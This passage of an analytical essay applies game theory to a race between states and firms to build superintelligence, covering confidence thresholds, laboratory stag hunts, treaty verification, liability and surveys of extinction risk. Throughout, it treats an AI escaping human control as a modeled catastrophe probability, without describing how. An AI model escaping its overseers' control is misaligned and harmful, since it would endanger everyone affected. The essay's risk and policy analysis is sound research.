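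Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so each company in the model gains as much as before from going faster. Even requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the modeled chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 percent.

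In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide their resources between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the larger the share each puts into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. With few competitors, firms may put some of the extra resources into safety.

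The models also differ on what happens if one company slows down alone. UChicago Harris' *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) reports Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that rivals should slow down too if the company's commitment is convincing. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, and under a different prize structure they might not slow down at all. A matrix with two choices can't represent a partial response, so it may make unilateral restraint look less or more effective than it would be.

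### What the models mean by holding back, risk and a cutoff

The cutoffs in the table are not rival estimates of one number, because the models define restraint and risk differently.

| Model | Holding back means | Risk means | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base matrix, running example | not building at all | the chance that the winner's AI escapes | 10% against a rival who holds back; none below 100% against a racer |
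| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | taking more precautions | the chance of disaster that remains after the winner's precautions | none, because teams choose a degree of safety |
| Abraham and colleagues, one choice | building at the baseline pace | the harm added if either country accelerates | 0.24, or 2.7 percentage points of added risk |
| Abraham and colleagues, repeated choices with a grim trigger | keeping to the baseline pace until the other accelerates | the same | 0.024 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round |
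| Root | cooperating instead of sabotaging the rival | the accumulated danger of misuse, misalignment and proliferation | cooperation becomes possible when accumulated risks are large enough |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, evenly matched sides | building more slowly and with no risk | a 15% chance that a racing winner loses control | a catastrophe 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good for a stable pause; 8.86 times for a dominant one |
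| Gan | spending a smaller share of computing power on capability research | the cumulative hazard over the whole race | none, because companies choose a speed |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | spending more on safety and less on speed | the chance of doom if AGI arrives | a critical number of firms, above which they race for an AGI they expect to be harmful |

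## How sure each side must be that the other will hold back

Above the first cutoff, the players can end up both holding back or both racing, depending on what each expects the other to do. We can calculate from the payoffs how confident a player must be that the other will hold back before doing the same becomes the better choice.

### The confidence a player needs

A player can make two mistakes. If it races against a rival who would have held back, it loses qD − (1 − q)W compared with holding back. In the running example, that is 1 point at a catastrophe probability of 20 percent. If it holds back against a rival who races, it loses (1 − q)(W + L)/2 compared with racing, or 0.8 points. Let r be the probability, in the player's own judgement, that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then better when

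r[qD − (1 − q)W] > (1 − r)(1 − q)(W + L)/2.

If W and L are equal, this simplifies to

r > (1 − q)W / (qD).

If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, a player has to be 0.8/1.8, or 44 percent, sure that its rival will hold back. The table gives the confidence needed at other probabilities and when losing the race is worse.

| Catastrophe probability | Losing costs 1 | Losing costs 3 | Losing costs 9 |
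|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% | 90% | 96% |
| 15% | 63% | 77% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 41% | 64% |
| 50% | 11% | 20% | 38% |

The cost of losing, L, doesn't affect the first cutoff, but it matters as soon as a player doubts that the other will hold back. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, a player must be 44 percent sure of the other's restraint to hold back when L is 1, and 62 percent sure when L is 3. A player that thinks losing is as bad as catastrophe must be 80 percent sure.

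Some of the doubt will be about how likely the rival thinks catastrophe is. Suppose A puts catastrophe at 15 percent but thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B puts it below 10 percent, where racing is dominant for B. A can then be at most 60 percent sure that B will hold back, which is less than the 63 percent it needs, so A races. B may also put catastrophe at 15 percent and race because it has the same doubt about A.

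Assurance games can differ widely in how sure each side must be that the other will hold back. In Grace's "safety-or-suicide race", each side must be 80 percent sure, because a side that holds back alone does much worse than one that builds. At a 15 percent risk, the evenly matched example from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* requires only 31 percent, half as much as the base matrix, because a side that pauses may still win. If either side's AI can escape, the confidence needed falls from 100 percent to zero as q rises from 10 to 11.1 percent.

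### Risk dominance

A player who knows nothing about its rival might treat the rival's two choices as equally likely. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called a choice risk dominant if it is the better one at those even odds, a definition that Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, also use. Setting r to one half in the condition above makes holding back risk dominant when

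q > (3W + L) / (3W + L + 2D).

In the running example, this cutoff is 4/22, or 18.2 percent. When the probability of catastrophe is between 10 and 18.2 percent, both players prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but racing has the higher expected payoff for a player who thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back. At 15 percent, for instance, mutual restraint is worth 0 to each player and mutual racing is worth −1.35, but such a player expects −0.93 from racing and −1.1 from holding back.

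The top of this range rises as losing the race gets worse, to 25 percent if L is 3 and to 40 percent if L is 9. Even odds are only a benchmark, because a government usually knows something about its rival that could make the rival seem more or less likely to hold back.

### What people do in laboratory stag hunts

Economists have tested whether people choose the risk dominant option by paying them to play stag hunts, where choosing the stag corresponds to holding back and choosing the hare to racing. In *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001) had 192 people each play one of three games for 75 rounds. In all three, a player had to be 80 percent sure that their partner would choose the stag for it to be worth choosing too, but the games differed in how much a player gained by making the better choice. *Optimization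 incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* later separated the effect of that gain from the effect of the two options' relative riskiness. Riskiness sharply affected what people chose, but increasing the gain while keeping riskiness the same had no effect.

Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight experiments, including one by Battalio and colleagues. The 970 participants changed partners between rounds and could not communicate before playing. In both games where the stag was risk dominant, most participants chose it by the eighth round. In games where players had to be between 50 and 90 percent sure that their partner would choose the stag, the share choosing it ranged from 0 to 90 percent. So people sometimes coordinate on the better outcome even when the alternative is safer.

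For a cleaner comparison, Dal Bó and colleagues ran an experiment with students at Brown University. In the main version, 70 students played 16 stag hunts at once, for 15 rounds, with a new anonymous partner each round. If both players chose the stag, each got 90 points, and if both chose the hare, each got 60. The payoffs for mismatched choices varied from game to game. The table lists four of the games, each with the catastrophe probability at which holding back in the running example takes as much confidence in the other player as choosing the stag.

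| Confidence needed | Equivalent catastrophe probability | Chose the stag, first round | Chose the stag, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 11% | 40% | 9% |
| 62% | 15% | 47% | 20% |
| 44% | 20% | 73% | 84% |
| 24% | 32% | 84% | 97% |

In the game that required 62 percent confidence, only 47 percent of players chose the stag at first. Players who noticed this did better by switching to the hare, and by the last round most had. In the game that required 44 percent, 73 percent chose the stag at first, so the stag was the better choice. The same reasoning predicts the direction of change in 13 of the 16 games. In the other three, the share choosing the stag fell even though it started high enough to make the stag the better choice.

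However, the confidence a game required did not by itself determine what players chose. In one game that required 43 percent, more than 90 percent of one group ended up choosing the stag, while in another group the share fell below 20 percent. Students also chose the stag more often when they played a single game instead of 16 at once. In the single game that required 62 percent, the share choosing the stag rose with experience, although the hare was the safer choice. A payment scheme designed to remove the effect of risk aversion made almost no difference.

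These results apply only partly to states. The students knew the payoffs, saw the results of each round and had little to lose. Governments disagree about the payoffs and may not find out what a rival has done until it is too late. Governments can also talk, inspect each other and draw on decades of experience with the same rival, which these experiments ruled out. A race to superintelligence has no practice rounds, so the first-round figures are probably the better guide. A government that expected its rival to behave as the students did in the first round would race at a catastrophe probability of 15 percent and hold back at 20 percent.

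### The case for imperfect verification

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a treaty against building superintelligence could work even if verification is far from perfect. They grant the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. On those assumptions, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The AI would have to be strong enough to defeat any military, so losing control of it would be disastrous. Even a controlled AI would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country.

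Two of these dangers, attack and the concentration of power at home, make racing less valuable to the racer in particular. If they halve the value of winning, then at a 15 percent probability of catastrophe, the confidence each side needs that the other will hold back falls from 63 to 41 percent.

Katzke and Futerman then say that a state would break an agreement only if the probability that the other side was complying fell below a critical level. This is the same quantity as r. They illustrate the game with a matrix.

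| As printed | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The pairs in the top right and bottom left cells of the matrix seem to be reversed. The text describes a game in which a player should defect against a defector. But if A's payoff comes first, as is usual, the matrix makes cooperating better for A whatever B does, since 10 is more than 0 and 2 is more than 1. That would be a harmony game, with no need for trust. With the two pairs swapped, the matrix is an assurance game, and a player needs to be only 1/9, or about 11 percent, sure that the other will cooperate.

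Their numerical example is much more demanding. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and it regards that as equally disastrous whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about survival therefore faces a 10 percent chance of ruin if it builds and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 percent sure of China. (In the base matrix, where the United States might also lose the race, the same values require 82 percent.)

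The 11 percent in the matrix and the 90 percent in the example differ because losing the race is much worse in the example. In the corrected matrix, cooperating alone is just 1 point worse than mutual defection, whereas in the example a rival's victory is as bad as extinction. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put survival first, so the example fits their argument better. Each side would therefore need good, though not perfect, verification that the other is holding back.

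They also claim that the critical level of confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. That is true if the gap widens because catastrophe is worse, but not if it widens because losing is worse. When L rises from 1 to 3 at a catastrophe probability of 20 percent, the payoff of mutual racing falls from −1.8 to −2.6, yet the critical level rises from 44 to 62 percent.

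Katzke and Futerman suggest that two states might trust each other simply because each knows the other is rational. This seems too optimistic. In an assurance game, it is also rational to race against a rival who is expected to race, so knowing that a rival is rational isn't enough to predict whether it will race or hold back. They argue more plausibly that verification could establish initial trust, which would grow as each side saw the other comply.

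### How much an inspection can add

An inspection can miss many violations and still make a side confident enough to hold back. Suppose A puts catastrophe at 15 percent and is 50 percent sure that B is complying, but needs to be 63 percent sure to hold back. If an inspection would catch a racing B 42 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing makes A 63 percent sure. If A starts out only 30 percent sure, the inspection has to catch 75 percent of violations. If A starts out 50 percent sure but the penalty for losing is 3, the inspection has to catch 71 percent.

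Below the first cutoff, inspections must instead deter a rival who wants to cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* models this case with illustrative payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances alone, 1 if both race and 0.6 if it pauses alone. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its program and both get 1. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying, although a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

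A higher detection rate deters cheating and also improves the payoff to a country that pauses alone. At a detection rate of 50 percent, cheating alone is worth 2.1 and pausing alone 0.8, because the pausing country has an even chance of responding in time. Leaving aside the cost of inspections, this is an assurance game in which each side needs to be only 33 percent sure that the other will pause. At a detection rate of 40 percent, each needs to be 57 percent sure. Inspections can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game and then reduce how sure each side must be, but mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

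Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that is behind can catch up by cheating. In the paper's model, catching up takes 12 months if the cheating begins at the start of the pause and 5.7 months if it begins two years in. Inspectors then have less time to find the violation, so monitoring must be more intensive, which costs more. With the assumed costs, both countries have reason to keep to the agreement until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about month 32, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start.

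### When inspections expose secrets

*Agreements Have a Clock* counts only the resources that monitoring uses up. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that what inspectors might learn matters more. In their model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, and monitoring would never have to be perfect. But an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. An agreement has to be transparent enough to reassure one side without making the other insecure, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

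In the running example, suppose that complying reveals secrets worth 0.3 and that a side that races keeps its secrets. At a catastrophe probability of 20 percent, the confidence each side needs that the other will hold back rises from 44 to 61 percent. Inspections then help only if they raise each side's actual confidence by more than that increase. If the secrets are worth more than 1, racing is again the better reply to a rival who holds back, and no amount of confidence is enough.

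Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case of failure. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. The office responsible for hiding those programs was also responsible for Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Inspections thorough enough to clear Iraq would also have shown how to attack him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

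Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them in shipyards. They reached no such agreement on aircraft. Factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were.

Better inspection methods can sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty succeeded with narrower checks, including a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

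Katzke and Futerman say that a superintelligence project would be more like a battleship than an aircraft, because it would need huge data centers that satellites can see. States could expose fewer secrets by keeping these data centers separate from the computers that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman also argue that the stakes are so high that states should accept some loss of secrecy.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe take the opposite view of AI in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. They place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and are part of the same economy. Inspectors would have to see algorithms, training data and patterns of use, which could expose trade secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe would rather leading states and companies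 agreed on markers or separate hardware that make military AI recognizable. That might help with arms control, but it would not stop a race to superintelligence.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Katzke and Futerman also expect arms control for AI in general to fail. They think a ban on superintelligence alone is different because such a project would stand out from ordinary AI development. This is the weakest step in their reply, because companies sell increasingly capable models long before anyone has superintelligence, and they train them in the same kind of data center a superintelligence project would use. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check than a ban on superintelligence, but it would restrict valuable commercial AI, which makes mutual restraint less attractive.

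### Which checks exist for AI

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines three verification tasks: finding computers, checking that known computers aren't running a large training run, and confirming that reported test results are authentic. But better algorithms can make up for a limit on computing power. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not yet ready to use, and Scher allows that some may prove undesirable.

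Cryptography might help verify an AI agreement, as the missile sensor did for the 1987 treaty. With a zero-knowledge proof, one party can prove a statement to another without revealing the data behind it. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that, as of early 2025, such proofs still required enormous extra computing power and did not keep a model's design secret. It describes confidential computing, which protects data inside the hardware while a program runs, as more promising for international agreements.

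A hidden data center is harder to deal with, because no check on declared computers will find it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that outsiders can detect a facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, but it relies on a single analysis for this. It cautions that the finding doesn't establish how small a facility must be to escape notice, and that active concealment needs more study. Katzke and Futerman concede that detection would become harder if developers could train superintelligence on far fewer chips or spread the work across many sites. An inspection that found nothing would then add much less to either side's confidence.

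## The argument that a shared catastrophe deters nobody

Inspections are useful above the first cutoff because each side would hold back if it could be sure the other would too. But in *The Suicide Region* (2025), the finance scholar David Tan argues that if an escaped AI would ruin both sides equally, the danger gives neither side a reason to wait, however terrible it is.

### A race to deploy first

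In finance theory, it is usually better to delay an investment that is uncertain and hard to undo. A patent owner, for example, can build a factory now or wait and learn more, and waiting becomes more valuable as uncertainty grows. Even competitors may all wait. The United States and China are instead speeding up AI development, and Tan wants to explain why.

He models the race as a preemption game, in which players choose when to act and the first to act gains at the other's expense. Either side can deploy AGI at any time, and the game ends when one does. The side that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Waiting allows more safety research, which makes the AGI more likely to stay under control, but a side that waits may end up as the follower.

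Let W be the value of a controlled AGI, s the follower's share of it, and I the cost of deployment. As before, q is the probability of catastrophe and D is the harm it does to each side. The payoffs are

leader: (1 − s)(1 − q)W − qD − I

follower: s(1 − q)W − qD.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of leading:

(1 − 2s)(1 − q)W − I.

D has disappeared, because the follower suffers the catastrophe too. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". Each side wants to move just before the other, which pushes deployment earlier until leading is worth no more than following. Deployment therefore happens once the prize W reaches

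I / ((1 − 2s)(1 − q)).

Suppose W is 1, D is 9, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, deployment costs 0.1 and the follower gets no share. The leader's expected payoff is −1.1 and the follower's is −1.8, so leading is better by 0.7. If D doubles to 18, the payoffs fall to −2.9 and −3.6, and leading is still better by 0.7.

These formulas may understate the pressure to race. Tan describes defeat as the end of the follower's sovereignty, but gives the follower a payoff of zero if the leader keeps control, the same as if nobody had deployed. If the payoff for defeat were −1, as in the running example, the advantage of leading would rise to 1.5.

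The same argument applies to companies. The political economist Wioletta Dziuda points out that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part in the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026).

### The suicide region

A leader with an expected payoff of −1.1 would have been better off if nobody had deployed. For deployment to be worth its risks, the prize has to exceed

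(I + qD) / ((1 − s)(1 − q)),

which is 2.375 in the example. But the two sides deploy once the prize reaches 0.125. In the range between these values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", each side expects a loss from deploying but a larger loss from letting the other deploy first. His commentary for the Lowy Institute compares AGI to a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding. Nobody would build it in a normal market, he writes, but states might if the prize were the world.

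| Cost of catastrophe | Prize at which the sides deploy | Prize at which deployment is worth its risks |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.125 | 2.375 |
| 18 | 0.125 | 4.625 |
| 99 | 0.125 | 24.875 |

The suicide region widens as catastrophe gets worse, because its upper edge rises while its lower edge stays fixed. The sides deploy at the same point as before, so a worse catastrophe doesn't make anyone deploy who would otherwise have waited. But the range of prizes at which they expect to lose by deploying is wider.

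### Whether the rival is racing or waiting

If deployment is free and the follower gets nothing, the upper edge of the suicide region is the first cutoff, because both come from the same condition, that deploying alone is worthwhile when (1 − q)W is larger than qD. Inside the region, a side would rather lead than follow, but would like it even better if nobody deployed. These are the preferences of an assurance game. With a prize of 1 and a deployment cost of 0.1, the region covers every probability of catastrophe from 9 to 90 percent.

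The widening of the region therefore has a hopeful side, since a larger D also lowers the first cutoff.

D also cancels out in the base matrix if B races, so A gains (1 − q)(W + L)/2 by racing too. If B holds back, A gains (1 − q)W − qD by racing, which falls as D rises. Tan's payoffs cover only the first case, because the follower's payoff assumes that the leader has already deployed. The table shows both gains at a 20 percent risk, and how sure A must be that B will hold back before A holds back too.

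| Cost of catastrophe | Gain from racing if B races | Gain from racing if B holds back | Confidence A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 100% |
| 9 | 0.8 | −1 | 44% |
| 18 | 0.8 | −2.8 | 22% |
| 99 | 0.8 | −19 | 4% |

D cancels out completely only if A is certain that B will race. If A has any doubt, a worse catastrophe gives it more reason to hold back. Tan's result and the first cutoff are compatible, and the disagreement is about what each side should expect of the other.

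The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues has the same cancellation, but it also allows for a rival who keeps to the slower pace. In its repeated version, a country can respond when the other cheats. Tan's game ends at the first deployment, so the follower never gets another move.

### The contrast with nuclear weapons

Tan argues that mutually assured destruction worked because a side that waited survived. In his nuclear example, waiting has a payoff of about zero, and a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + qD)/(1 − q), where q is now the chance that the strike fails to disarm the enemy. This threshold rises with D, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. He writes for the Lowy Institute that mutual destruction in the AI race is "merely a baseline condition."

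But when the follower gets nothing, the upper edge of the suicide region has the same formula as the nuclear threshold. The two cases differ only because Tan assumes that a nuclear rival waits and an AI rival deploys. If a nuclear power expected an attack whatever it did, waiting would not protect it either.

Still, a side that is confident of controlling its AI faces no deterrent comparable to retaliation, which deters even a state that trusts its own weapons.

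### Whether restraint can last

Mutual restraint could also be stable today and break down later. As safety research lowers the risk, deploying alone will eventually become worthwhile, and each side will want to act just before the other does. Tan calls a similar problem with verification "breakout" instability. As long as inspections show a rival is far from AGI, a side can safely wait. Once they show the rival is close, the side that is behind may rush out an unsafe AGI in self-defense.

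Suppose, in the running example, that the risk is 20 percent this year and 15 percent next year, and that both sides expect to race next year. Racing next year would give each side −1.35, while deploying alone now gives −1, so each wants to deploy now. But if the risk will fall to 5 percent by next year, racing then would give each side −0.45, so each does better to wait.

With W equal to L, a side that expects its rival to wait until next year does better to wait too if

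(q₀ − q₁)D > (1 − q₀)W,

where q₀ is the risk this year and q₁ the risk next year. D matters again because waiting makes deployment safer. From 20 percent, the risk must fall by more than 8.9 percentage points to make waiting worthwhile. If catastrophe costs 99, it only has to fall by more than 0.8 points. Restraint is therefore most likely to unravel when safety research is slow.

### When one side can change the risk

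The cancellation works only if catastrophe is equally likely whether or not A races. It fails if a second racer adds to the danger, as in the case that gave the second cutoff, or if A's restraint makes B less hasty, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect.

At a 20 percent risk, A gets −1.8 by racing against B in the running example. If A stays out and B uses the extra time to make its AI safer, A does better if B's risk falls below 10 percent. If catastrophe costs 99, a reduction from 20 to 19 percent is enough. When restraint lowers B's risk in this way, a worse catastrophe makes restraint more attractive, even if B is certain to deploy. Tan's model makes AGI safer as research time increases, but it compares leader and follower at the same deployment date, so it does not count any safety benefit of delay in the follower's payoff.

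The clearest counterexample is Fudenberg and Koh's model. Both firms share the disaster as fully as Tan's players do, yet a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing because the leader can reduce the risk by slowing down. A firm can also pause alone and benefit from its rival's wish to avoid disaster. So D cancels only when both sides would suffer equally and neither can change the risk.

The cancellation can also fail in the other direction. Suppose A thinks its own AI has a 10 percent chance of escaping and B's has a 20 percent chance. With the payoffs from Tan's example, leading gives A −0.1 and following gives it −1.8, so the advantage of leading is 1.7 instead of 0.7. If D doubles, the advantage rises to 2.6. Tan calls the extra incentive the "saviour premium" and sees this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If each side believes it is the safer one,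 both will hurry, and the side more worried about catastrophe may hurry more.

He therefore expects little from a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightens governments. If governments only conclude that catastrophe would be worse than they thought, the deployment threshold stays the same, and a side that trusts its own safety work may speed up. But a disaster could also make catastrophe seem more likely. If both sides raised their estimate of its probability from 5 to 20 percent, the running example would change from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game.

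### Making the leader pay

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses can work, because they don't change the payoffs. One of his two remedies is a liability that only the leader pays. If the leader owes P when its AI escapes, its payoff falls by qP while the follower's stays the same. In the example, a P of 3.5 removes the advantage of leading.

A revision from May 2026 sets the liability at 2D, or 18 in the example. Catastrophe costs the two sides 2D in total, and none of that cost affects the choice between leading and following, so the liability has to replace all of it. Each side would then deploy only if the expected benefits exceeded the expected harm to both. (The 2025 version's formula sets the required liability at zero when the follower gets nothing, although its own thresholds imply that it should be D.)

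Nobody can collect damages after extinction, so Tan proposes in the revision that each developer deposit money in advance, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. A developer loses its deposit if it deploys an AGI without independent safety certification, whether or not the AI escapes. The penalty therefore applies before any catastrophe and doesn't depend on a court surviving one.

The deposit would have to be nearly as large as the prize itself. A leader killed in the catastrophe is not affected by losing money, so in the example the forfeiture is a penalty only in the 80 percent of cases where the AI stays under control. The deposit must therefore be worth at least 0.875 to remove the advantage of leading. Tan acknowledges that 2D would exceed the resources of any company or state, and that a leader might willingly forfeit its deposit in exchange for world dominance. He thinks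 liability would work best for disasters that people survive, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. He also argues that liability would reduce the risk of extinction, because a developer can't know in advance which kind of disaster a misaligned AGI would cause.

A government could require such deposits from the companies it regulates, but the United States and China have no regulator above them. They would have to agree on a custodian and trust it to keep the money out of the winner's reach.

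A smaller penalty could still help if each side has some trust in the other. In the base matrix at 20 percent, a guaranteed penalty of 0.4 for racing lowers how confident each side must be that the other will hold back, from 44 to 22 percent. Tan's liability has to be much larger because it must deter a side that is sure its rival will deploy.

### Sharing the prize

Tan's other remedy is a "windfall clause", a commitment by the winner to share the gains from AGI. If the follower receives half, leading has no advantage and still reduces the leader's payoff by 0.1, so neither side wants to go first. In the example, a share of about 44 percent is enough to remove the incentive to go first. The revision proposes a larger share, one that would delay deployment until the two sides' combined expected payoff is positive. That share is qD/(I + 2qD), or about 49 percent here, and it approaches half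 as catastrophe gets worse.

This remedy is needed because the winner is assumed to gain complete dominance, but a dominant winner could break its promise to share without consequence. A side that doubts the promise will still want to lead.

Sharing the technology during the race would avoid the need for such a promise. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every company publishes its capability research immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each company's research adds to the danger of the AI they all use. In the model, the companies slow down to the pace they would choose jointly. Much of the slowdown comes from ending the contest for the prize. That change alone would close more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule when the risk at full speed is 75 percent, and 69 percent when that risk is 25 percent. In practice, companies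 publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use the findings without publishing their own.

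## Estimating the real inputs: probabilities, values and what the rival is doing

To apply one of these games to two real rivals, we need to know how likely each thinks catastrophe is, how it weighs catastrophe against winning, and what it expects the other to do. Surveys and economic models offer some evidence, but most published figures measure something other than these inputs.

### The probability the matrix needs

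People who work on AI often state a "P(doom)", their probability that AI will kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity. It usually covers every cause, every developer and any date. The q in the matrix is the narrower chance of catastrophe if the player races. The player has to compare q with the chance of catastrophe if it holds back, which the base matrix sets at zero when both sides hold back.

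Suppose an American official has a P(doom) of 20 percent, well above the 10 percent cutoff in the running example. But 5 of those 20 percentage points come from terrorists misusing AI that already exists, and 8 come from AI that a third country will eventually build whatever the United States and China do. Mutual restraint would still leave a 13 percent risk of catastrophe, so it is worth −1.17 instead of 0. Racing against a rival who holds back is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, which is better. The official is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, although comparing 20 percent with the cutoff would imply an assurance game.

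In general, if a risk b remains when both sides hold back, racing alone stops paying once the total risk exceeds

(W + bD) / (W + D).

In the official's case, that is 21.7 percent.

A published P(doom) can also be too low to use in the matrix, because it may take into account the chance that no race happens. For example, someone may think there is an even chance that governments will prevent a race, and put the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent without a race and 14 percent with one. Their P(doom) is the average, 8 percent, but the figure to use in the matrix is 14 percent. With a remaining risk of 2 percent, that is above the cutoff of 11.8 percent, so this person is in an assurance game.

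### What AI researchers believe

The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The 2,778 participants, 15 percent of those contacted, had recently published in six leading AI venues and took the survey in the fall of 2023. Some answered one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

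| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |

The last question is the closest to q because it specifies loss of control. Its median answer was 10 percent, which is also the first cutoff in the running example. If the respondents all shared that example's values, about half would be in a prisoner's dilemma and the other half would be at or above the cutoff.

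But the answers are not consistent with each other. Losing control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from losing control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Different people answered each question, but the wording is a more likely explanation than a random difference between the groups. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events. A shift that large could move a respondent's estimate across any cutoff discussed so far.

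None of the three questions mentions a race, so some respondents may have assumed strict regulation. Another question asked respondents to assume that AI will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is closer to the condition used in the matrix, because it assumes that someone builds the AI. Respondents to this question gave an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, a median probability of 5 percent and a mean of 9 percent.

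Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the survey's questions presuppose an existential risk, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part. If other skeptics also declined, the figures are too high, and the error could be large because the response rate was 15 percent.

The survey is also old for such a fast-moving field. Its respondents expected to wait 22 years for AI that could prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. Three years later, OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematical results, one of the events that prompted *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026). People who underestimated the speed of progress may also have misjudged the danger, though we can't tell in which direction.

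### Where the 15 percent comes from

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* bases its 15 percent risk on this research, but the number is not itself a survey result. The paper accepts that median forecasts of extinction are about 5 percent, but argues that a wider range of catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of human control, is much more likely. It cites the 38 to 51 percent of researchers who gave such disasters at least a 10 percent chance, and an older survey's estimate of a 31 percent risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes.

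The argument has two weaknesses. Grace and colleagues' questions asked about permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so their 5 percent median already covers both. And the share of researchers who think a risk is at least 10 percent is not an estimate of the risk. Still, 15 percent is close to the survey's means, and it's a reasonable choice for someone who gives weight to the most worried respondents. A lower risk would make a mutual pause harder to sustain in the paper's model.

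The paper also argues that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Its evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the creation of national safety institutes. This shows growing concern up to 2024, but people may be more concerned because they think catastrophe is more likely, not because they think it would be worse, and the paper's model treats likelihood and severity as separate inputs. American policy has also changed direction since then. Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration wants to dismantle regulatory barriers to winning the race.

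### Newer estimates

Several researchers at the leading companies gave higher figures in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10 percent (BBC report in Slashdot, *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). The safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but said there was a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

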